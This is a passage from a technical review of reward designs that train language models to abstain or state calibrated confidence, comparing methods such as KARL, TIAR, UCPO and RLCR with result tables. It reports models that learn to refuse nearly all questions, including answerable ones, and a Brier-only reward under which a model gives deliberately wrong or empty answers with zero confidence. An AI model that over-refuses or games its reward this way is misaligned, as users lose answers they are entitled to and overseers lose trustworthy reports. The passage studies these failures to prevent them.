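The second reason fits the CRAG runs with documents. Before training, Llama got 48.8% right and abstained on 7.7%, so its average q over all questions was between about 0.49 and 0.57. For Qwen, the range was 0.49 to 0.62. Training with the two-way reward, under which the models answered nearly everything, raised accuracy to 60% for Llama and 54% for Qwen. Answering everything therefore earned about as much reward as abstaining at the start, and more once accuracy had improved.

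It fits the runs from memory less well. In those runs, the two-way models answered nearly all CRAG questions and got only 43% (Llama) and 35% (Qwen) right, so answering everything would still have lost 0.14 and 0.29 points per question. If the models tested from memory also trained without documents, they probably met the condition for collapse, yet they kept answering 55% and 34% of the questions with good accuracy. This is consistent with the theory, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient for collapse.

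Some models may escape because they improve quickly enough. About 40% of the logic-puzzle model's early responses ran over the length limit, and each received a penalty of 1.5λ. Even if every other response had been correct, the average reward would have been at most 0.6 − 0.6λ, which is negative for any λ above 1. Within 100 steps, fewer than 1% of responses were too long. In the runs at λ = 2 and λ = 5, the average reward for answering was therefore negative at first and became positive as the model learned.

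Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a control. They trained models on logic problems that, like their program-checking task, offered a safe verdict that always earned a reward and a riskier one that earned a reward only if a checker approved it. In the control runs, the riskier verdict was rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the base model's initial success rate, so improving earned no extra reward. With the initial payoff 5% below break-even, all four models with the real checker recovered from an early decline, while all four controls collapsed. Across seven experimental conditions, including abstention on GSM8K, no run that started above break-even collapsed.

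Short training could explain at most part of TruthRL's result. According to Pan and colleagues, the CRAG training set has 656 questions, and their runs took 20 steps of 64 questions each, or about two passes through the data. Wei and colleagues tried between one and three passes, which would be about 10 to 31 steps at that batch size. Che and colleagues' models collapsed within ten steps, so 20 steps can be enough for a collapse, but the same number of steps could have much less effect with a different learning rate or batch size. The logic-puzzle runs with moderate penalties lasted 312 steps without collapsing.

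Whether the average reward is positive or negative is more informative than whether it rose. A model on the plateau that Che and colleagues describe has an average reward just below zero. On CRAG, the four TruthRL models in the first table scored between +0.16 and +0.37 points per question, which is too high for a model on that plateau. On MuSiQue, all four scored between −0.08 and −0.01. These scores are consistent with a collapse, but also with models that know few of the answers and decline most of the questions.

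## Can rewards for abstaining be set question by question?

A fixed penalty pays 0 for every abstention, whether the model avoided an error or gave up a question it would have got right. Several groups vary the reward for abstaining, r, from question to question instead. They typically sample the model several times on each training question, estimate from the samples whether it can answer, and reward abstention only where it cannot. On a question i, answering then earns

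(1 + λ)q_i − λ − r_i

more than abstaining on average, and each question has its own threshold, (r_i + λ)/(1 + λ).

The table applies this to the earlier mixture of 80% hard questions (q = 0.25) and 20% easy ones (q = 0.95) at λ = 1. The last column gives the shared push, without the common factor p(1 − p), for a model that answers all questions equally often.

| r on hard / easy questions | Threshold, hard / easy | Gain from answering, hard | Gain from answering, easy | Average gain |
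|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.22 |
| −0.3 / −1 | 0.35 / 0 | −0.2 | +1.9 | +0.22 |
| +1 / −1 | 1 / 0 | −1.5 | +1.9 | −0.82 |

In every row the best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. The second row also removes the shared push towards abstaining, because it makes abstaining worse than answering on easy questions and only slightly better on hard ones. The third row makes that push almost four times as strong as the fixed reward does, even though it looks like the more natural way to teach a model its limits. Varying the reward by question is therefore not enough to prevent collapse, which also depends on the size of the reward for abstaining on hard questions.

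### Questions labeled in advance

No estimate is necessary if the developer already knows which questions have an answer. *Abstain-R1* uses such labels. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explains what information is missing, and anything else earns 0. (A valid format earns another point in both cases.) An ablation varied the reward for abstaining on answerable questions:

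| Reward for abstaining on answerable questions | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-3B) | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| −0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| −1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

In the second row, abstaining on an answerable question earned no more than a wrong answer, so the reward gave no incentive to abstain on those questions. The model still abstained on 36.2% of them, up from 17.3% after the supervised warm-up. Evidently, rewarding abstention on the unanswerable questions, about 30% of the training set, also made the model abstain more on the answerable ones. A penalty of 1 prevented most of this increase. A model trained without any unanswerable questions abstained on only 0.5% of the answerable ones and got 67.5% of them right, so even with the penalty, including unanswerable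 questions somewhat worsened results on the answerable ones.

Refusals can spread to answerable questions much more when the questions are unfamiliar. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to answer from supplied documents and made some questions unanswerable by swapping the relevant documents for irrelevant ones. Refusing an answerable question was penalized as heavily as answering wrongly. Refusals of answerable questions still rose from 17% to 92% on StrategyQA, a test set the model had not trained on, when relevant and irrelevant documents were mixed. An extra reward for relevant reasoning lowered this only to 86%. StrategyQA questions often need a reasoning step that no document states, so the model may have treated them as unanswerable.

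Like the reward that Song and colleagues tested, these labels do not teach a model to decline solvable problems that are too hard for it. The *Abstain-R1* reward even gives "I don't know" on such a problem one point less than a wrong guess. To reward abstaining on these problems, the developer has to estimate the model's ability.

### KARL and the abstention trap

*KARL* makes the estimate during training, from the eight responses that GRPO samples anyway. If at least one response is correct, the question counts as solvable. Correct answers then earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1.

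The design responds to a failure that *KARL* calls the abstention trap. With fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1, Llama-3.1-8B quickly abstained more and answered fewer questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With the smallest batch size, it ended up abstaining on everything. Most of the groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups, rewarding abstention more than an error makes abstention more likely. Che and colleagues list the trap among the effects they derive from their theory. Before training, the model got 38.7% of the questions right and abstained on 6.0%, so its average q was below 0.45 and their blanket-answering condition holds.

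*KARL*'s reward has a different effect from the fixed reward only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When a group has only two of these outcomes, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their rewards, so only their ranking matters. Both rewards give the same ranking. A correct answer ranks above an abstention, and an abstention ranks above a wrong answer if no response is correct. In a group with two correct answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions, *KARL* lowers the advantage of abstaining from 0 to −0.58, but it also weakens the penalty for a wrong answer, whose advantage rises from −1.41 to −0.58.

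The results on Natural Questions fit this. The last two columns give points per hundred questions.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1/0 reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 | +0.4 |
| *KARL* reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | +22.0 | −6.0 |
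| *KARL*, two stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 | −7.4 |

Used alone, the question-by-question reward gave nearly the same result as the fixed one. The improvement came from adding a first stage, in which half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers and abstentions score the same on those questions, so groups without a correct answer cannot push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the *KARL* reward for every question. When all first-stage questions used the plain reward, abstentions disappeared and never came back, because the model no longer sampled any.

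Compared with the fixed reward, the two-stage model gives 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per hundred questions. This is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that when a response is judged by the rest of its group, GRPO retains only part of the effect that responses have on one another's rewards, and its update may then not be the gradient of any objective. In *KARL*, for example, a single correct answer among seven abstentions turns each abstention's reward from +1 to −1. GRPO subtracts the group average, so this drop raises the correct answer's advantage. For a model that rarely answers, the threshold for answering is therefore one half, the same as under GRPO with any fixed penalty.

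### Measuring ability before training

The method in *To Answer or to Abstain*, Abstention-Aware RL, estimates each question's success rate before training, using a version of the search model that never abstains. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. An abstention earns

r = 1 − s^γ

where s is the estimated success rate, with a floor of 0.05, and γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. If the estimate is accurate, answering is better when q + q^γ is above 1. With γ = 1, this puts the threshold at 0.5, and the gain from answering is 2q − 1, exactly as with a fixed penalty of 1. The shared push is then the same too. Lowering γ to 0.2 moves the threshold to about 0.25 and turns the average gain in the 80/20 mixture from −0.22 to +0.19. The lower threshold does the work here.

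When the model refuses more often than the estimates predict, the method corrects for this by moving r towards −1. Suppose the estimates predict 20% refusals and a question has a base reward of 0.2. Once refusals exceed about a third of the batch, r drops below zero and refusing earns less than a wrong answer. GRPO's division cannot cancel this correction, because the correction changes which of the two outcomes earns more.

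Qwen2.5-7B, trained without a supervised warm-up and with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining, refused 99.9% of questions, even though answering had the higher expected reward whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right. In a group of wrong answers and refusals, only the order of the rewards matters to GRPO, so it treats a reward of 0.05 for abstaining like one of 0.5. This probably explains much of the refusal.

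| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Warm-up | Correct | Refused | Accuracy on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed r = 0 | No | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Fixed r = 0.05 | No | 0.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Abstention-Aware RL, γ = 0.2 | No | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Fixed r = 0 | Yes | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed r = 0.2 | Yes | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Abstention-Aware RL, γ = 0.25 | Yes | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |

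After a warm-up, the method was only about two points more accurate than a fixed reward with a similar refusal rate. Without a warm-up, it avoided a total collapse. The runs had no KL anchor but did keep the policy's entropy (its randomness) above a set level, which may have helped.

### Adjusting the advantages

Pan and colleagues start from a similar idea in TIAR. They propose that an abstention earn 1 − 2q̂, where q̂ is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group, so the reward ranges from +1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. At λ = 1, the average reward for answering is 2q − 1, which already varies with difficulty, although they argue that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Subtracting 1 − 2q only doubles the gap between answering and abstaining to 2(2q − 1). The threshold stays at one half, and an unfavorable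 shared push becomes twice as strong.

Using this reward in GRPO lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points, because changing the reward for abstaining also shifts the advantages of the answers. TIAR therefore calculates the usual advantages, then adds 1 − 2q̂ to those of the abstentions. In a group with two wrong answers and six abstentions, the kind of group that causes the abstention trap, each abstention's advantage rises from 0.58 to 1.58.

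The measured effect is small. Pan and colleagues compared TIAR with the fixed reward on 31 test sets, scoring how well each method's abstentions matched the questions that call for them. TIAR scored higher on 17 of the sets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, against 72.7% for the fixed reward. With only one training run per method, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, change more of the calculation. They normalize correct and wrong answers among themselves, without the abstentions, and set the advantage of an abstention to g times that of a correct answer:

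g = [W/(U + W)] · (1 − U) − [C/(C + W)] · U

Here C, W and U are the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first term encourages abstention when errors are common, and the second discourages it when the model abstains a lot on a question it can often answer. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of about +1.1. With two correct answers, two wrong answers and four abstentions, the advantage is −0.08.

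UCPO also discards every group that lacks either a correct or a wrong answer. This removes the groups that cause the trap, but also most of the direct signal from questions the model cannot answer. If q is 0.02, at most 15% of groups of eight contain a correct answer.

The formula has no sharp threshold. In large groups, the abstention rate stops changing when g is zero, which happens at 22% abstention for q = 0.9, 44% for q = 0.5 and 62% for q = 0.2. A model at that balance declines more than a fifth of the questions it would get right nine times in ten. Adjustments for small groups may shift these percentages.

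When trained on mathematics with a fixed reward of 0.5 or 0.8 for abstaining, Llama-3.1-8B learned to abstain 100% of the time. With UCPO, it abstained on 39% of the test problems and was right on 28% of those it answered, compared with 20% after plain GRPO. At λ = 1, the answers it gave after UCPO still lose points on average. When Zeng and colleagues removed the adjustable factor g, abstention rose to about 80%.

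### Agreement among samples

All these estimates need correct answers to compare with. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, instead use agreement among the model's sampled answers. The model always writes an answer and then adds "sure" or "unsure", which they count as an abstention. A second model groups ten sampled answers by meaning. A response earns a point for "sure" if at least five of the ten share its meaning, or for "unsure" if fewer do. A separate reward for correct answers still uses the reference answer.

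Without that second reward, the model called itself unsure about nearly everything, because a scattered set of wrong answers marked "unsure" earns the full confidence reward. With it, Qwen2.5-7B trained on one set of factual questions kept almost all of its accuracy on another, TriviaQA (51.3%, from 51.7%). Llama3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 37.1% to 21.7%, counting "unsure" answers as abstentions. Because the model writes an answer even when unsure, it can keep learning to be correct, as can models trained to report their confidence.

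### Costs and errors of the estimates

The thresholds in this table assume accurate estimates. The *KARL* thresholds include GRPO's division, but the Abstention-Aware RL threshold leaves out both that division and the batch correction.

| Design | Needed in advance | Extra sampling | Answering pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abstain-R1* | Answerability labels, reference explanations | None | The question is answerable |
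| *KARL* | Reference answers | None | q is above about 0.2 (0.5 if the model rarely answers) |
| Abstention-Aware RL | Reference answers, a model that never abstains | A pass over the training set | q is above 0.25 (γ = 0.2) |
| TIAR | Reference answers | None | q is above 0.5 |
| UCPO | Reference answers | None | No sharp threshold |
| Semantic confidence | Reference answers for the accuracy reward, a model that compares meanings | None | At least half of the samples agree |

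Rewarding agreement can reinforce a consistent mistake. If a model gives the same wrong date eight times in ten, it still earns the confidence reward for saying "sure" and loses only the accuracy reward. Checking against a reference avoids this error but can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that guesses blindly among four options produces at least one correct answer in 90% of groups of eight, so *KARL* would usually penalize it for abstaining. Smaller groups make the opposite error of missing what the model knows. With four responses per question, the *KARL* model abstained on 56.8% of Natural Questions, compared with 40.6% with eight.

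Estimates from the current group stay up to date but become noisier as the model abstains more often. If only one of eight responses contains an answer, q̂ is either 0 or 1. An estimate made before training is less noisy but can become outdated. Suppose a question starts with a success rate of 0.3 and γ is 1, so that abstaining earns 0.7. If training raises the success rate to 0.6, answering still earns less on average than abstaining, although an updated estimate would favor answering.

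None of the designs starts from how bad an error is. A developer who considers an error three times as bad as a correct answer is good wants a confidence threshold of 0.75. The courage factor in Abstention-Aware RL can only set thresholds up to 0.5, and *KARL* has no setting for the severity of an error. Both can keep a model answering partly because they require less certainty.

### Who measured coverage during training?

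None of these studies reports coverage during training on a fixed set of questions that the base model could answer. *Abstain-R1* comes closest, with a curve of accuracy on answerable questions. The curve rises during training, so the model had not stopped answering, though it may still have refused some questions it could solve. *KARL* plots correct answers and abstentions over all questions. Correct answers keep rising with its method, so the models in those runs had not stopped answering altogether either.

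*To Answer or to Abstain* plots the overall refusal rate, which levels off within 20 to 30 steps, but the model could hold a stable rate of 25% by refusing hard questions, easy ones or both. Besides the abstention rate, *UCPO* tracks the accuracy of the answers given and an F1 score that also falls when the model abstains too much. Neither measure separates the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. An and Xu count abstentions on questions the original model answered correctly, and Rajapakse and de Rijke count refusals of answerable questions, but both do so only after training. Pan and colleagues publish no training curve for TIAR.

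## Is it better to train a stated confidence and decide afterwards?

In most of the methods described so far, the model abstains during training, and each abstention hides what its answer would have earned. Alternatively, the model can answer every training question and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. When people later use the model, a program shows the answer if c is above the break-even threshold t* and otherwise shows "I don't know". An answer with c = 0.8 is shown at λ = 3, where t* is 0.75, but not at λ = 9, where t* is 0.9. The developer can therefore change the penalty λ without retraining the model.

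### The Brier score

The reports have to be accurate for this to work. One way to train them is with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. Let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is (Y − c)², and lower is better, so training subtracts it from the reward. A wrong answer with a report of 0.9 costs 0.81, and a right answer with the same report costs 0.01. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected cost is

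q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on c, so the cost is lowest when c = q. Statisticians call a scoring function proper if honest reports score best in this way. The slope of the expected reward with respect to c is

2(q − c)

This slope contains no factor p(1 − p), because the model always answers and the grader always checks. Take a question with q = 0.9 at λ = 4.5. If a model trained to abstain answers it once in a thousand tries, the reward pushes its answering logit up by only 0.00045. If a model trained to report has let c fall to 0, the slope on c is 1.8. (The two numbers are on different scales, but only the first shrinks towards zero as the model falls silent.)

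Shared parameters do less damage here too. In the earlier mixture of 80% hard questions (q = 0.25) and 20% easy ones (q = 0.95), a component common to all reports would settle at the average, 0.39. That is below the threshold at λ = 4.5, so the program would hide every answer. But the slopes at that point are −0.28 on hard questions and +1.12 on easy ones, which gives training a strong signal to tell them apart. In the simulation by Che and colleagues with a strong internal signal, the model trained to abstain answered no questions, while the model trained to state its confidence answered 44.2%, close to the best possible 46.9%.

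A proper score protects the model only if it gives a usable signal at every value of c. When Che and colleagues made the score constant for all reports below t*, so that the slope there was zero, the learned reports fell to the threshold. The results were no better than before at any anchor strength, and sometimes worse.

### Why correct answers need a reward of their own

If the Brier score is the whole reward, a model that reports its true probability of being correct (c = q) still has an expected penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.21 at q = 0.3 and 0 at q = 0. It can therefore increase its reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0. With honest reports, the slope of the reward with respect to q is 2q − 1, which is negative when q is below one half, so the model has an incentive to become less accurate on hard questions.

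In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model they had already trained to answer well and continued training it with the Brier score alone as the reward. Its accuracy fell to zero, and it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

The remedy is to add a reward α for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes

αq − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q(α − 1 + 2c) − c²

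For a given report c, the slope of the expected reward with respect to q is α − 1 + 2c. The smallest possible c is 0, so the slope is positive for every c only if α is above 1. Che and colleagues derive this condition and use α = 2 in their runs.

Damani and colleagues use α = 1 in their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), and prove that the best policy is then to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability. The most likely answer is best because the expected reward with honest reports is q², which increases from q = 0 to q = 1.

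The two results are compatible. The proof for RLCR identifies the best policy, while the stricter condition concerns the gradient on the way there. Equal weighting (α = 1) is safe in principle but leaves no margin when c is 0. A correct answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², so at c = 0 the model gains nothing from being right, much as when it abstains. If q is also 0, the slopes of the expected reward in q and c are both zero, and a gradient learner would stay put. Everywhere else at least one slope is nonzero, but progress is slow close to that point. For an honest model (c = q) at q = 0.02, the slope towards better answers is 0.04 with α = 1 and 1.04 with α = 2.

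In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the Brier term doubled, which is equivalent to α = 0.5. With this reward, an honest model earns less than a deliberately wrong one whenever q is below one half. The table gives accuracy on the hard part of DeepMath-103K, a mathematics set, and on a version of HotpotQA, which asks questions about supplied passages, with some of the passages removed.

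| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 41.9% |
| α = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 39.8% |
| α = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At α = 0.5, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, as the formula predicts. By the end of training, some responses under such rewards were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training a confidence report can therefore also make a model stop answering if the reward gives too little weight to correctness. But on BigMath, another mathematics set, the run with α = 0.5 was about as accurate as the one rewarded only for correctness.

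The logarithmic score is riskier. Its penalty is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) bases its reward on this score. The score is proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can outweigh it in every case. At α = 1, deliberately answering wrong and reporting a confidence near 0 has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever q is below about 0.65.

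Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with confidence 0. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not do this and was only 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the Brier version.

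Another way to protect accuracy is to apply the score only to the part of the response that discusses and states the confidence. When Damani and colleagues did this in one run, accuracy held at 62.0%, but the stated confidences distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a stated confidence. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question, without a KL anchor and without dividing advantages by the standard deviation.

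The next table compares RLCR with plain 1/0 training and two other baselines. It shows the calibration error and the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The last three columns are averages over six question sets that the models were not trained on.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | Ranking score |
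|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Plain 1/0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Plain reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54.0% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The best-known figure, a reduction in calibration error of up to 90%, comes from the HotpotQA columns. It appears in *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, MIT EECS's summary for general readers. Compared with plain training, the reduction was about 54% on the unfamiliar sets and about 62% when Damani and colleagues trained and tested the models on mathematics. A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large for a developer who wants to set a confidence threshold at 0.75 or 0.9.

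Low calibration error also does not guarantee useful abstention. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 0.62 for every answer has no calibration error, yet the program would show all of its answers at λ = 1 and none at λ = 3. This failure shows up in the ranking score, where RLCR's 0.69 is a modest improvement over chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a constant report of 0.62.

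The abstention row doesn't show which model would make better decisions about when to answer. This baseline uses the equivalent of λ = 1. To compare it with RLCR, Damani and colleagues told the trained model never to abstain and asked for a confidence number instead. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that abstention training teaches little about stating probabilities.

RLCR's benefits depended on the model. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.38 after plain training, but 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.36. The confidence reports also took more computing time, since the average HotpotQA response grew from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out the written analysis at test time reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

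### A report read from inside the model

Che and colleagues trained confidence reports on the same question mixture that had made their models stop answering, and kept the leave-one-out advantages and the threshold of 0.818. A linear head, a small added component that computes a weighted sum, read the confidence from the model's internal state after the question, so the model did not write it.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, coverage ended at 98%, accuracy at 94% and the Brier score at 0.05. The models trained to abstain had almost stopped answering by the tenth step.

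These averages don't show how well the head separates easy questions from hard ones. High coverage of the easy questions is good only if the hard ones stay below the threshold. If Che and colleagues measured accuracy and the Brier score on the same questions, reporting a constant confidence of 0.69 would have given the smaller model a Brier score of 0.21, and a constant 0.94 would have given the larger one 0.06. The trained reports did about as well as these constants. The runs show that the models kept answering and improved, but they are much weaker evidence that the models chose well which questions to answer.

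Che and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not test written confidence. They point to other research suggesting that a model's stated confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. A head that outputs a number directly also avoids a difficulty that arises when the model has to sample that number as text.

### Written reports start out high

A model has to sample a confidence such as "0.3" to state it, so the softmax factor that slows the learning of abstention also applies here. This matters because models rarely state low numbers, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a mathematics training set. All three models mostly chose from a few high values, whether the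 answer was right or wrong, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5.

Suppose that on a question with q = 0.3, a model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.30 in the other 1%. The honest report, 0.30, earns 0.42 more on average, but the push on its logit is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be about 25 times as strong. This is the same saturation as before, but here the model gives too many wrong answers rather than too few right ones, because its high reports pass the threshold too often.

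When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the calibration error fell, but the ranking score did not rise during training and the model kept stating only a few confidence values. It solved problems 39.1% less often on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, yet its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. On the mathematics test benchmarks, however, RLCR reached a ranking score of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model, so the high starting confidence values slow learning but do not prevent it.

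Their remedy is a supervised warm-up. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. They select equally many examples for each target value, so the model trains on low targets as often as high ones. It learns to state the target confidence from all of the selected responses, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

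| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 45.4% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Warm-up only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 46.4% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

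When combined with four other methods of training confidence, the warm-up also lowered calibration error and raised the ranking score, and on average it did not reduce accuracy.

### The scoring function can tilt the reports

All proper scores are highest on average at c = q, but they differ in how much they penalize reports above or below q. The Brier score is symmetrical. At q = 0.7, reports of 0.9 and 0.5 each lose 0.04 on average compared with an honest report. Tan and colleagues also test a reward that gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Under this reward, the report of 0.9 loses 0.13 and the report of 0.5 loses 0.05, so a model that cannot judge its chances exactly does better to err on the low side. Some other rewards penalize low reports more than high ones.

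They ordered eight rewards from most to least tolerant of overconfidence and trained three small models with them. As predicted, the models' reports mostly became less overconfident along this order. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format. However, Qwen2.5-3B trained with the cautious reward had an accuracy of 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 51.1% with the Brier score at α = 1.

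Tan and colleagues also prove that any reward that encourages both honesty and accuracy is a weighted combination of three-way rewards, one matched to each threshold t, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. For each threshold, the model counts as answering when c is above t. Equal weights give the cautious reward above. Weights of 2(1 − t) give the RLCR reward, and raising α to 2 adds a fixed bonus of 1 for a right answer.

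If all the weight is on a single threshold, the reward becomes the ordinary three-way reward with a fixed penalty. A report just below the threshold then gets the same reward as a report of 0, so the model gets no training signal from the difference. RLCR can be seen as spreading the reward over many penalties so that the model can always learn from some of them. The drawback is that a developer who cares about only one penalty also has to train the model on all the others.

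### Direct abstention against reported confidence

The strongest case for deciding during training is RLEC, a method by He and colleagues that trains a model to answer or abstain according to a target in the prompt. They compared it with RLCR by hiding RLCR's answers whenever c was below the target. The table uses the same shortfall and score measures as the earlier comparison of RLEC's versions, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9.

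| Model | Method | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall | Score, all questions pooled | Score, benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 | 0.188 |

RLEC has a smaller shortfall than RLCR at both model sizes. It scores higher than RLCR with the larger model but lower with the smaller one. The score is a fair measure for both methods because each trains on a version of it. RLEC's reward at the end of training equals the score at the target in the prompt, and He and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward is twice the integral of the score over all targets.

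The shortfall of the smaller RLCR model is probably misleading. It was also 0.090 on GSM8K, where the model was right 93.1% of the time when it answered everything, which is enough to meet every target. A shortfall of 0.090 is exactly a tenth of 0.9, the result if the model never reported a confidence of 0.9 or more, abstained on every question at the highest of the ten targets, and received an accuracy of zero for it. The same number appears for MATH-500, AIME and MMLU-Pro. If this explanation is right, the smaller RLCR model was too cautious at the highest target, and its answers were not less accurate than users were promised.

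With the 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC's score advantage comes mostly from factual questions. RLEC scored −0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with −0.311 for RLCR, and −0.015 on AA-Omniscience, compared with −0.173. Both methods would have scored higher on these sets by abstaining on every question. RLCR was slightly ahead on MATH-500, AIME, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR also scored higher on both factual sets, so these results do not establish that direct abstention is better at detecting missing knowledge.

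RLEC offers finer control than RLCR, in steps of 0.01. The RLCR model wrote its confidence to only one decimal place, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would not change which answers it gave. RLEC could also abstain on more questions than RLCR when the target was high. This may be a weakness of this RLCR model more than of confidence reports in general. Wang and colleagues trained reports in steps of 0.01, and a linear head has no such steps.

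When He and colleagues compared the larger models at equal coverage, the two methods had similar error rates. RLEC was slightly better when all questions were pooled, and RLCR was slightly better when the benchmarks were weighted equally. RLCR's confidence ranking was therefore about as good as RLEC's, and much of the difference in the table may come from where the threshold fell. A developer could choose a better threshold for RLCR using a separate set of questions with known answers, which He and colleagues did not try. They also did not give RLCR the warm-up that Wang and colleagues recommend.

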